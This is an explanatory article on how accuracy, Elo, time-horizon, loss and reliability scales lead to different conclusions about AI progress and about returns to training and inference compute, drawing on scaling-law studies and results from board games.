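# Elo, task time horizon and item-response scores: how the choice of scale changes conclusions about returns to compute

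## Why the same progress looks slow on one scale and steady on another

The same progress in artificial intelligence can flatten out on one capability scale, rise in a straight line on another and rise faster and faster on a third. A capability scale is a rule that turns a model's observed performance into a number. To track progress, researchers give successive models the same tests and plot the results by date or against compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run each model. The simplest scale is accuracy, the share of test questions a model gets right. Others include Elo ratings, which come from chess; the time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time; and ability scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number that the research institute Epoch AI fits to results from many tests.

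### Five models, three curves

Suppose a developer releases five models one after another and tests each on the same large set of equally hard tasks. The first model succeeds on half of them, and each later model gains one unit of log-odds over the one before. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that succeeds three times in four has odds of 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so gaining one unit of log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

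| Model | Log-odds | Accuracy | Elo rating | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 73% | 174 | 2.7 |
| C | 2 | 88% | 347 | 7.4 |
| D | 3 | 95% | 521 | 20 |
| E | 4 | 98% | 695 | 55 |

Someone who plots accuracy sees gains of 23, 15, 7 and 3 points, and may well conclude that progress is slowing. On the Elo scale, each model is about 174 points better than the last, so the plot is a straight line. The odds of success multiply by 2.7 each time, so the step from D to E adds about 35 to them, nearly twice what all the earlier steps added together. All three sets of figures come from the same successes and failures by the same five models, and differ only in the arithmetic applied after the test.

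The logistic curve converts log-odds *x* into accuracy *p*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Accuracy plotted against log-odds is an S-shaped curve, steepest at 50% and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%. An increase of 0.1 in log-odds raises accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points in the middle of the curve, but by less than 0.2 points at 98%. Converting log-odds to Elo only changes the unit. By convention, 400 Elo points mean tenfold odds. One unit of log-odds means 2.72-fold odds, so it equals 400 × log₁₀(2.72), or about 174 Elo points. The Elo column treats each task as an opponent rated zero. That zero is arbitrary, because adding 1,000 points to every model and task would change no prediction.

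How progress looks when measured by accuracy also depends on where the series begins. If the developer had started four generations earlier, at log-odds of −4, accuracy would have gone from 2% to 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%, and progress would have seemed to accelerate.

The example assumed steady gains in log-odds, so it doesn't show that log-odds is the true scale. If five successive models instead scored 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, accuracy would rise by a steady 10 percentage points, but the Elo gains would be 70, 77, 94 and 141 points. A reader of the Elo chart would report that progress is speeding up.

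### Ceilings and saturation

Accuracy is a bounded scale. No model can score above 100%, so gains must eventually shrink, however fast models improve. Elo ratings, odds and time horizons are unbounded. A bounded scale often has an unbounded counterpart. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game without draws. A player's win rate against a fixed opponent can never exceed 100%, but the player's Bradley-Terry strength can grow without limit. This strength is a positive number, and its ratio to the opponent's strength gives the odds of winning. An Elo rating is the same strength on a logarithmic scale.

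A test often saturates before any model reaches the top score, meaning that it has become so easy that it no longer separates the best models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces this through scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to genetics, on which guessing earns 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% by 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting the number. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical ceiling is near 93%.

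Converting such scores to log-odds does not solve the problem, because the result depends on the assumed ceiling. The step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 is 0.16 log-odds units if the ceiling is 100% and 0.39 if it is 93.5%, so a guess about how many questions are bad more than doubles the apparent advance. The underlying gain of 1.5 percentage points in accuracy could also be partly noise.

An unbounded scale can also saturate, because the tests behind it are finite. In early 2026 METR, the research organisation that introduced the time horizon, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the model was solving some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence for setting an upper limit. Saturation therefore widens the error bar on the time horizon, whereas on accuracy it bunches scores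 together. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, described the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

### Returns per unit and returns per doubling

The worked example left out how much compute each generation used. When progress is plotted against compute, "diminishing returns" can mean two things, which writers often confuse. It can mean that returns diminish per unit of compute, so each extra operation produces less improvement than the one before. It can also mean, as a much stronger claim, that returns diminish per doubling of compute, so going from 2 to 4 units produces more improvement than going from 4 to 8.

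Fogelson and colleagues argue that once a model's error rate on a benchmark is small, it falls roughly as a power law in training compute, which means that each halving of the error rate requires multiplying compute by the same factor. With the exponent from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, that factor is about 90, or six and a half doublings. A model that starts with a 10% error rate would therefore improve as follows.

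| Compute | Accuracy | Halvings of the error rate | Average tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0 | 10 |
| 90 | 95% | 1 | 20 |
| 8,100 | 97.5% | 2 | 40 |
| 729,000 | 98.75% | 3 | 80 |

Returns per unit of compute diminish sharply in every column. The first 89 extra units raise accuracy by 5 points, halve the error rate and increase the number of tasks per failure by 10. The next 8,010 units raise accuracy by 2.5 points, halve the error rate again and increase the number of tasks per failure by 20.

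The table's columns show different returns to each doubling of compute. Accuracy gains shrink from 5 points to 2.5 to 1.25 with successive 90-fold increases. Halvings of the failure rate come at a constant rate per doubling, so they form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Tasks per failure show increasing returns, since each 90-fold increase adds twice as much as the last. One person could say that returns to compute are diminishing and another that capability is growing exponentially, and both could be describing this table correctly.

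Returns per doubling matter so much in this debate because compute at the frontier has grown exponentially. If it doubles at regular intervals, a constant gain per doubling becomes a constant gain per year. Many analysts count effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data, and which doubles even faster. Fogelson and colleagues note that the trend can continue only if revenue keeps pace with spending. For that question, the measure to watch is the gain from each added unit of compute, which shrinks as compute grows.

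### Order, differences and ratios

Whether any column can be said to show the real size of the advance depends on what kind of scale each one uses. The usual terms for kinds of scale come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who was writing after a British scientific committee had spent seven years arguing over whether human sensation can be measured. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) suggested that the members disagreed about the meaning of "measurement", and proposed sorting scales by how far their numbers can be transformed and still serve their purpose.

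On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where any set of numbers works as long as harder minerals get higher numbers. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences also have meaning. The steps from 10 to 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are equal, and they are still equal in Fahrenheit, as 50, 68 and 86. Ratios change in the conversion, so 20°C is not "twice as hot" as 10°C. On a ratio scale, such as temperature measured from absolute zero, ratios have meaning too. In kelvins, 10°C and 20°C are about 283 and 293, a difference of about 3.5%.

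All the scales in the worked example put models A to E in the same order, so "Model E is better than model D" holds on any of them. Log-odds and Elo also agree about the relative sizes of differences, since one is a multiple of the other, but accuracy and odds distort those differences in opposite directions. "Progress slowed after model B" is a claim about differences, so it needs an interval scale. "Twice as good" needs a ratio scale. The British radio station Coast FM's news item *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) used that phrase, reporting METR's trend as AI getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months.

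The time horizon in METR's trend doubles, but skill does not necessarily double with it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 models, and estimated how hard the tasks were for the models themselves. They found that a rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Time horizon is therefore a ratio scale for task length but can be a weaker kind of scale for capability.

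The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson objected in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who use Stevens's scheme to decide which statistics to allow ignore both old criticisms and newer methods of data analysis. Stevens himself had conceded that psychologists often get useful results from averages that an ordinal scale does not strictly permit. For AI, the scheme is probably best used to check whether a particular claim needs only the order of the models or also the size of the gaps between them.

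### What people conclude from the curves

These gaps matter because people cite diminishing returns to argue that AI will level off, and cite capability doubling every few months to argue that it won't. The second argument relies heavily on METR's chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople sharing the chart online, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

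The choice of scale also affects safety policy. Cotra describes a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the AI company Anthropic's published safety commitments. The threshold applies when AI is plausibly making overall capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. "Twice as fast" compares differences, so it needs an interval scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed basing shared safety standards on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He treats perplexity as equivalent to loss. The two rank models in the same order, but perplexity is the exponential of loss, so equal steps on one are unequal steps on the other. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures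 but objected that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

Researchers read the curves in four ways. Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT argued in 2025 that returns to compute diminish, because loss and benchmark scores approach a limit, and that cheap models will therefore catch up with expensive ones. Others argue that open-ended scales show otherwise. They rely mainly on work by METR, where Kwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale measures the size of an advance, so the evidence supports neither "improving exponentially" nor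 "hitting the wall". Fogelson and colleagues, who include Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, argue that the right scale depends on what the capability is for.

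## The case that returns to compute diminish, from loss and benchmark scores

The case for diminishing returns begins with prediction loss, the quantity developers try to reduce when they train a language model. For most of its training, a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss is the average, over a large sample of text, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, but no model can do this because most sentences could continue in several ways. Loss therefore has a floor above zero. Researchers call the part above the floor reducible, since better training can remove it.

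Returns to compute seem to diminish when measured by loss or benchmark scores, and also for the newer method of reinforcement learning. Some researchers boldly predict from this that a developer who spends thousands of times more than a rival will eventually have a model that is hardly better.

### The power law for loss

DeepMind's researchers measured how loss falls in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the study that produced the Chinchilla model. They trained over 400 models, which had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the results:

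total loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, and *E* the floor. If a developer divides a compute budget *C* in the best way between a larger model and more text, the reducible loss *L* depends on compute alone, with a new constant *A* and exponent α:

*L* = *A*·*C*^(−α)

A commonly used fit has *A* = 1070, α = 0.155 and a floor of 1.7. With these values, ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.155), or 0.70, a reduction of only about 30%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 90, times as much compute. At 10²³ operations the reducible loss is 0.29, and three successive tenfold increases bring it down to 0.20, 0.14 and 0.10. The gains are 0.09, 0.06 and 0.04, so on this scale even each doubling of compute gains less than the one before.

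The compute needed to halve the error depends heavily on the exponent, which is less certain than the formula suggests. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that DeepMind's fit of the formula was inconsistent with the results of DeepMind's other two methods. An earlier law from OpenAI had an exponent of about 0.057, which would mean that halving the loss takes about 190,000 times the compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) uses an exponent of 0.050 from the same OpenAI study, which raises the figure to about a million. Forethought's figure is for total loss, including the floor, and if the floor really is 1.7, a model with a total loss of 2 could never halve it. Halving the error can therefore take anywhere from 90 times the compute to a million times or more, or be impossible, depending on the exponent and on whether the error includes the floor.

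The power law has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the report warns that it is an observed regularity and could break down beyond current experience. A shortage of text might be one cause. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) points out that the classical laws assume an unlimited supply of fresh text. When developers have to reuse or paraphrase existing text, extra compute helps less, and the curve flattens sooner than the formula predicts.

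### Benchmark scores and reinforcement learning

Few people need text prediction for its own sake, so the case also needs evidence from tasks. Epoch AI compared models released up to early 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a maths benchmark. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training compute above 10²⁴ operations. On MATH Level 5 it rose by about 17 points, with much more scatter. Newer models also beat older ones trained with the same compute, so some of the rise probably came from better methods. Both figures are now out of date, and even at the time they left out OpenAI's o1 and other top models whose compute Epoch could not estimate.

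Twelve points per tenfold increase in compute is about 3.6 points per doubling. This constant return can't last, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. A 2023 analysis by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, projected smaller gains at higher pass rates. It estimated that a $10 million computing budget would give a pass rate of about 65% for computer programs written by AI. A budget of $100 million would raise this to about 75%, $1 billion to 80% and $1 trillion to 90%. But the record pass rates at the time were already higher, because users had found cleverer ways to apply existing models.

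A newer version of the argument concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct ones. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. Both show accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. A hundredfold increase in inference compute, which the model uses to think about each problem, raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. The training curve for the next model, o3, fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold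 increase.

Ord then asked how much compute it would take to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Earlier estimates suggest that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. By Ord's rule that reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, it would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. Companies could afford the first large increases because they started from almost nothing. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that reinforcement learning was using as much compute as pre-training by July 2025. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap jump in reasoning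 ability beyond GPT-5. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a later version of the argument, allows for "another jump or two".

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting models use longer chains of reasoning, but is cautious about the 10,000-fold figure because it rests on slopes read from a few points on charts whose compute axes had no numbers. A labelled chart in Ord's later version confirms the hundredfold range, which partly answers this objection. The more serious problem is that the slope depends on the training algorithm. In one comparison at much smaller scales, a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one. Epoch also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by roughly 5 to 10 times a year, so a high price at launch may not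 last.

Ord compares how much compute of each kind produces the same accuracy. Two models with equal accuracy on a test also have equal log-odds, so the exchange rate between the two kinds of compute would be the same if OpenAI had drawn the charts on another scale. Most claims about diminishing returns lack this strength, and returns to either kind of compute might not diminish on another scale.

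### Why cheap models would catch up

If each increase in compute buys a smaller drop in loss, outspending a rival should matter less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, worked out how fast this would happen. They imagined two developers who start with the same compute, *C*₀. Each year better hardware multiplies the compute a dollar buys by *g*ₕ = 1.4, and better algorithms multiply its effect by *g*ₐ = 2.8. Both developers get these gains. The "meek" developer has a constant budget of $1,000, so its effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The frontier developer also multiplies its spending by *g*ᵢ = 3.6 each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After *t* years the gap in loss is:

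Δ*L* = *A*·[(*g*ₐ*g*ₕ)^*t*·*C*₀]^(−α) − *A*·[(*g*ₐ*g*ₕ*g*ᵢ)^*t*·*C*₀]^(−α)

The first term is the meek developer's reducible loss and the second is the frontier developer's. The floor cancels out, because both models have the same one. With the Chinchilla values, the formula gives:

| Years | Frontier's compute advantage | Meek loss | Frontier loss | Gap | Meek loss ÷ frontier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
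| 0 | 1× | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.6× | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 46× | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 580× | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 340,000× | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 110 billion× | 0.0123 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 52 |

At first the frontier developer pulls ahead, because both models have plenty of loss left to remove and the frontier model removes it faster. After a few years the frontier model has little left to gain, while the meek model is still improving thanks to better chips and algorithms. From then on the meek model's loss falls by more each year than the frontier model's, and the gap closes. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time of the peak:

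*t* = ln[ln(*g*ₕ*g*ₐ*g*ᵢ) / ln(*g*ₕ*g*ₐ)] / (α ln *g*ᵢ)

This comes to 3.3 years with the values above, and to nine or ten years with OpenAI's older exponent. The richest developers could therefore have a large lead for a long period. Gundlach and colleagues call this period a "governance window", during which regulators could concentrate on a few companies.

The argument also holds only if a small gap in loss means a small gap in ability. Gundlach and colleagues offer two reasons to think it does. First, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the relation between loss and MMLU scores, and found that the gap in scores also grows and then shrinks. The lead lasted longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. Second, they calculated that an ideal observer would have to see about 2.65/Δ*L* tokens of text, where Δ*L* is the gap in loss, to tell with 95% confidence which of two models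 predicts it better. That is 13 tokens at the peak of the gap and about 220 after 20 years.

The second reason is weaker, because an average over ordinary text can hide the differences people care about. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this. Only a few tokens in a large body of text depend on elementary arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them. A tiny difference in average loss could therefore correspond to a large difference in what two models can do. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their argument holds for models trained by reinforcement learning or on their own synthetic data, since those models no longer just approach a fixed distribution of human text.

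They called their evidence from real models inconclusive. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models in a fixed low price range had been catching up with the best models overall. When they instead compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

### Which scales make the gap close

In 2026 Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the earlier paper, showed how much its conclusion depends on the scale. The problem is visible in the last column of the table. The difference between the two losses shrinks towards zero, but their ratio grows every year, so a measure based on ratios would show the frontier developer pulling further ahead.

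Their general result concerns any score *P*(*C*) that rises smoothly with compute, or at least never falls. Suppose one developer's compute grows as *a*^*t*·*C*₀ and another's as *b*^*t*·*C*₀, with *b* > *a* > 1. Fogelson and colleagues call the scale "meek" if, for every such pair,

*P*(*b*^*t*·*C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t*·*C*₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞

and "mighty" if the gap does not vanish. Every bounded scale is meek, and the proof is short. A score that never falls and cannot pass a certain value must approach some limit *M*. Both developers' compute grows without end, so both scores approach the same *M*. The leader can never be ahead by more than *M* minus the follower's score, and that distance shrinks to zero.

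This proof applies to any technology that keeps improving and any test with a maximum score, not just to language models. Accuracy scores therefore eventually converge because of the choice to measure accuracy.

On an unbounded scale, the gap between the two developers depends on how fast the score grows with compute. If the score is proportional to log *C*, their scores are proportional to *t* log *a* + log *C*₀ and *t* log *b* + log *C*₀, and the gap widens steadily with time. If the score is log log *C*, the gap is the logarithm of the ratio of those two expressions. The ratio approaches log *b*/log *a*, so the gap settles at log(log *b*/log *a*), which is about 0.66 with the growth rates in the table. If the score grows more slowly than log log *C*, so that *P*(*C*)/log log *C* → 0, the gap closes even though both scores keep rising.

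That last result requires that the rate at which *P* rises with log log *C* eventually either only increases or only decreases. Otherwise, a score could stay flat for long stretches and then rise in rare bursts. Even if its average growth were extremely slow, a gap would reopen each time the leader reached a burst before the follower.

Very few practical scales grow as slowly as log log *C*, which rises by only 0.69 when compute is squared, for example from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations. Knowing whether a scale has a ceiling is therefore usually enough to know whether a rich developer's lead will eventually disappear on it. Fogelson and colleagues also proved that the classification stays the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, although convergence then takes longer. Their results describe only the long run. On a meek scale, the gap still widens before it closes,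 and the theorems do not determine when it starts to close.

### How accuracy can flatten while reliability keeps rising

To connect loss with accuracy, Fogelson and colleagues extended an idea from an earlier dispute about the bottom of the accuracy scale. Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which were absent in small language models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method had produced many of these jumps.

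Suppose the answer to a sum is five tokens long and earns credit only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its accuracy is *p*⁵. As *p* rises evenly from 50% to 70% to 90%, accuracy rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when they gave arithmetic problems to models from the GPT-3 family. The jumps disappeared when they counted the wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer. With more test questions, even the small models performed above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

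Later work suggests that scoring explains many of the jumps but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that MMLU performance still rose sharply once loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models that differed only in their random starting point still fell into separate clusters under a continuous score. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also questions Schaeffer and colleagues' statistical test for emergence, because models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not pass its threshold.

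The same formula explains the flattening at the top of the scale. If *L* is the reducible loss, the chance of getting one token right is roughly e^(−*L*). For a question that needs *T* correct tokens, again treated as independent,

accuracy = (e^(−*L*))^*T* = e^(−*LT*) = e^(−*AT*·*C*^(−α))

When *LT* is small, e^(−*LT*) is close to 1 − *LT*. The error rate ε is therefore about *LT*, or *AT*·*C*^(−α), and taking logarithms gives

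log(1/ε) ≈ α log *C* − log(*AT*)

The right-hand side is linear in log *C*. In base 10, log(1/ε) is the "number of nines" of reliability, so 90% accuracy is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. The table below applies the exact formula to a model that starts at 5% accuracy, with α = 0.155.

| Compute | Accuracy | Gain in points | Nines | Gain in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – | 0.02 | – |
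| 100 | 23% | 18 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 49% | 26 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 1 million | 70% | 22 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 100 million | 84% | 14 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 10 billion | 92% | 8 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| 1 trillion | 96% | 4 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 100 trillion | 98% | 2 | 1.70 | 0.31 |

As compute increases, accuracy rises faster at first and then more slowly, while the gain in nines settles at about 0.3 per hundredfold increase in compute. The frontier model's lead therefore eventually shrinks when measured in accuracy but persists when measured in nines, although each measure can be calculated from the other. For the two developers in the earlier table, the formula gives the frontier model a lead of about 1.7 nines after 20 years, when both would score close to 100%.

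Experiments support the general shape of this curve. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues trained models at Apple with up to 17 billion parameters. After correcting for lucky guesses, they fitted −log(accuracy) = *A*/*C*^α, which has the same form as the formula above, to 12 benchmarks. They fitted it to the smaller training runs and then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 at worst, on a set of school mathematics problems. Each benchmark needed its own values of *A* and α, so the figure of 0.155 for loss does not apply to every task.

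The derivation also assumes that the tokens in an answer are independent, which they are not, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged. It relies on a close link between loss and accuracy, but *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites several studies in which benchmark results were noisy and only weakly related to loss. Faulty questions also limit how many nines a benchmark can measure. If 6.5% of the answers in the answer key are wrong, as on MMLU, even a perfect model would score only about 1.2 nines.

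### What to make of a score that levels off

A flattening accuracy curve does not prove that scaling has reached a limit, because accuracy would level off in the same way if reliability were improving steadily. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) fits an S-shaped curve to MMLU-Pro scores, finds that further tenfold increases in compute would soon add only 1 or 2 points, and concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to human-level AI. Even a correct estimate would not support that conclusion, because an S-shaped curve levels off whatever data it is fitted to. The estimate is also shaky, because it uses the Chinchilla exponent for the number of parameters, 0.34, as the exponent for compute.

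A better test is whether the error rate keeps shrinking by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute. In CSET's projections, the error rate falls from 35% to 25% to 20% over the first two tenfold increases, then halves to 10% over the next three. After the first step, it falls by about a fifth each time, even though the pass rate seems to be levelling off. Levelling off would be evidence of a real slowdown if the error rate stopped shrinking by a steady factor while the benchmark still had enough sound, unsolved questions to measure further progress.

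Even when reliability improves steadily in nines, each additional nine takes nearly three million times as much compute with the Chinchilla exponent. Returns per dollar therefore diminish sharply unless each nine is worth vastly more than the last. Forethought's essay is pessimistic about loss but concedes that real-world impact may scale much better than technical measures do. Still, the gains may not justify the spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved as the scaling laws predicted.

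A flat score means that more compute now yields few additional correct answers on that test. For someone who needs only those answers, a cheap model will soon be good enough, and the prediction by Gundlach and colleagues holds. Models with similar scores may still be far from equal on harder problems or in direct competition. Gundlach and colleagues pointed to competitive games as a possible exception, because a slight difference in performance can decide who wins.

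## Elo ratings and what games show about returns to compute

Games allow a direct test of this exception, because researchers can give one player more compute and count how often it wins. They usually report the results as Elo ratings. In several board games, ratings rose by a constant amount with each doubling of training compute and levelled off only near perfect play. Each doubling of a finished chess program's search time, however, tends to add fewer points than the one before. Votes on chatbot answers also produce Elo ratings, but these measure what voters prefer, and easy questions can limit how much higher a better model is rated.

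### From wins to ratings

In the Bradley-Terry model, the strengths γᵢ and γⱼ of two players give the chance that one beats the other:

P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. The Elo rating is *r* = 400·log₁₀ γ, and putting this into the formula gives

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)/400))

In games with draws, a draw usually counts as half a win, and the formula predicts the average score.

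The zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary, so whoever runs a rating list has to choose one, for example by fixing one player's rating. The developers of the chess program Stockfish warn that this makes ratings from different pools of players hard to compare.

Now suppose that a plot of ratings against the logarithm of compute is a straight line which rises by *s* points for every tenfold increase. Dividing by 400 gives log₁₀ γ = (*s*/400)·log₁₀ *C* + constant, which means that

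γ ∝ *C*^(*s*/400)

A straight line in Elo against the logarithm of compute is therefore a power law in strength. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, pointed out that power laws in games had sometimes gone unnoticed because researchers plotted Elo. If Elo rises by 400 points per tenfold increase in compute, or about 120 per doubling, strength grows in proportion to compute. On a steeper line, each extra unit of compute adds more strength than the last, and on a shallower line it adds less, even though the Elo gain per doubling is constant in both cases.

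The model can't give a finite rating to a player who wins every game, because a higher rating would always make that record more likely. Neumann and Gros had the reverse problem when they matched their programs against a perfect Connect Four player. The weakest program was almost 1,200 points below the perfect player, which means it would win about one game in a thousand. Several programs never won and received ratings of minus infinity. They solved this by adding players of intermediate strength. Ratings over a wide range depend on such players, and on the assumption that the rating gaps between them add up. That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one of the others and loses to the other.

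### What more training compute buys

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) tested this on Hex, a two-player game in which players take turns placing tokens, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns a game entirely by playing against itself. The network picks out promising moves, and a search looks ahead to check them. He varied the board size, network size and length of training, and played 1,024 games between each pair of saved versions. An existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so he set its rating to zero.

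On every board, the best rating for a given amount of compute started near the level of random play, rose by about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, and leveled off at perfect play. The slope was the same on all boards, although each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones summarized the slope as a rule that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time, but the slope implies a win rate of 70%. A win rate of two thirds corresponds to 400 points per tenfold increase.

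Jones noticed that the two-thirds rule also fits a very simple game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two thirds of the time, which is what the Bradley-Terry formula gives when strength equals compute. Perhaps a Hex player has a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, but Jones thought the similarity between the two games might be a coincidence.

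Compute used during play could also replace compute used for training. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute allowed a search about 15 times smaller at the same rating, until the search had shrunk to a single position. A tenfold increase in training compute was therefore slightly more effective than a tenfold increase in search. In Ord's estimate for OpenAI's o1, inference was more effective, and reinforcement learning needed twice as many tenfold increases for the same improvement. How much of one type of compute is needed to replace the other probably depends on the task and the training method.

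Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate part of the board after each move. They repeated each training run six times and rated 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players. In both games, strength grew as compute to the power 0.55, or 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. This trend broke only near perfect play, where the largest Connect Four networks came within ten Elo points of the perfect player. Neumann and Gros could not explain why their exponent was less than half of the one implied by Jones's results. They also found that a network's loss on positions labelled by a game-solving program poorly predicted how its strength would grow, which makes it risky to infer a small gap in ability from a small gap in loss.

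In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected ratings and computing power for 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and 104 Go programs. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, had used a similar figure of 200 points when planning its hardware.

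| Game | Elo per tenfold compute | Elo per doubling | Score with twice the compute | Growth in strength per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 151 | 70% | 18× |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 66 | 59% | 3.5× |
| Chess programs | 242 | 73 | 60% | 4.0× |
| Go programs | 246 | 74 | 60% | 4.1× |

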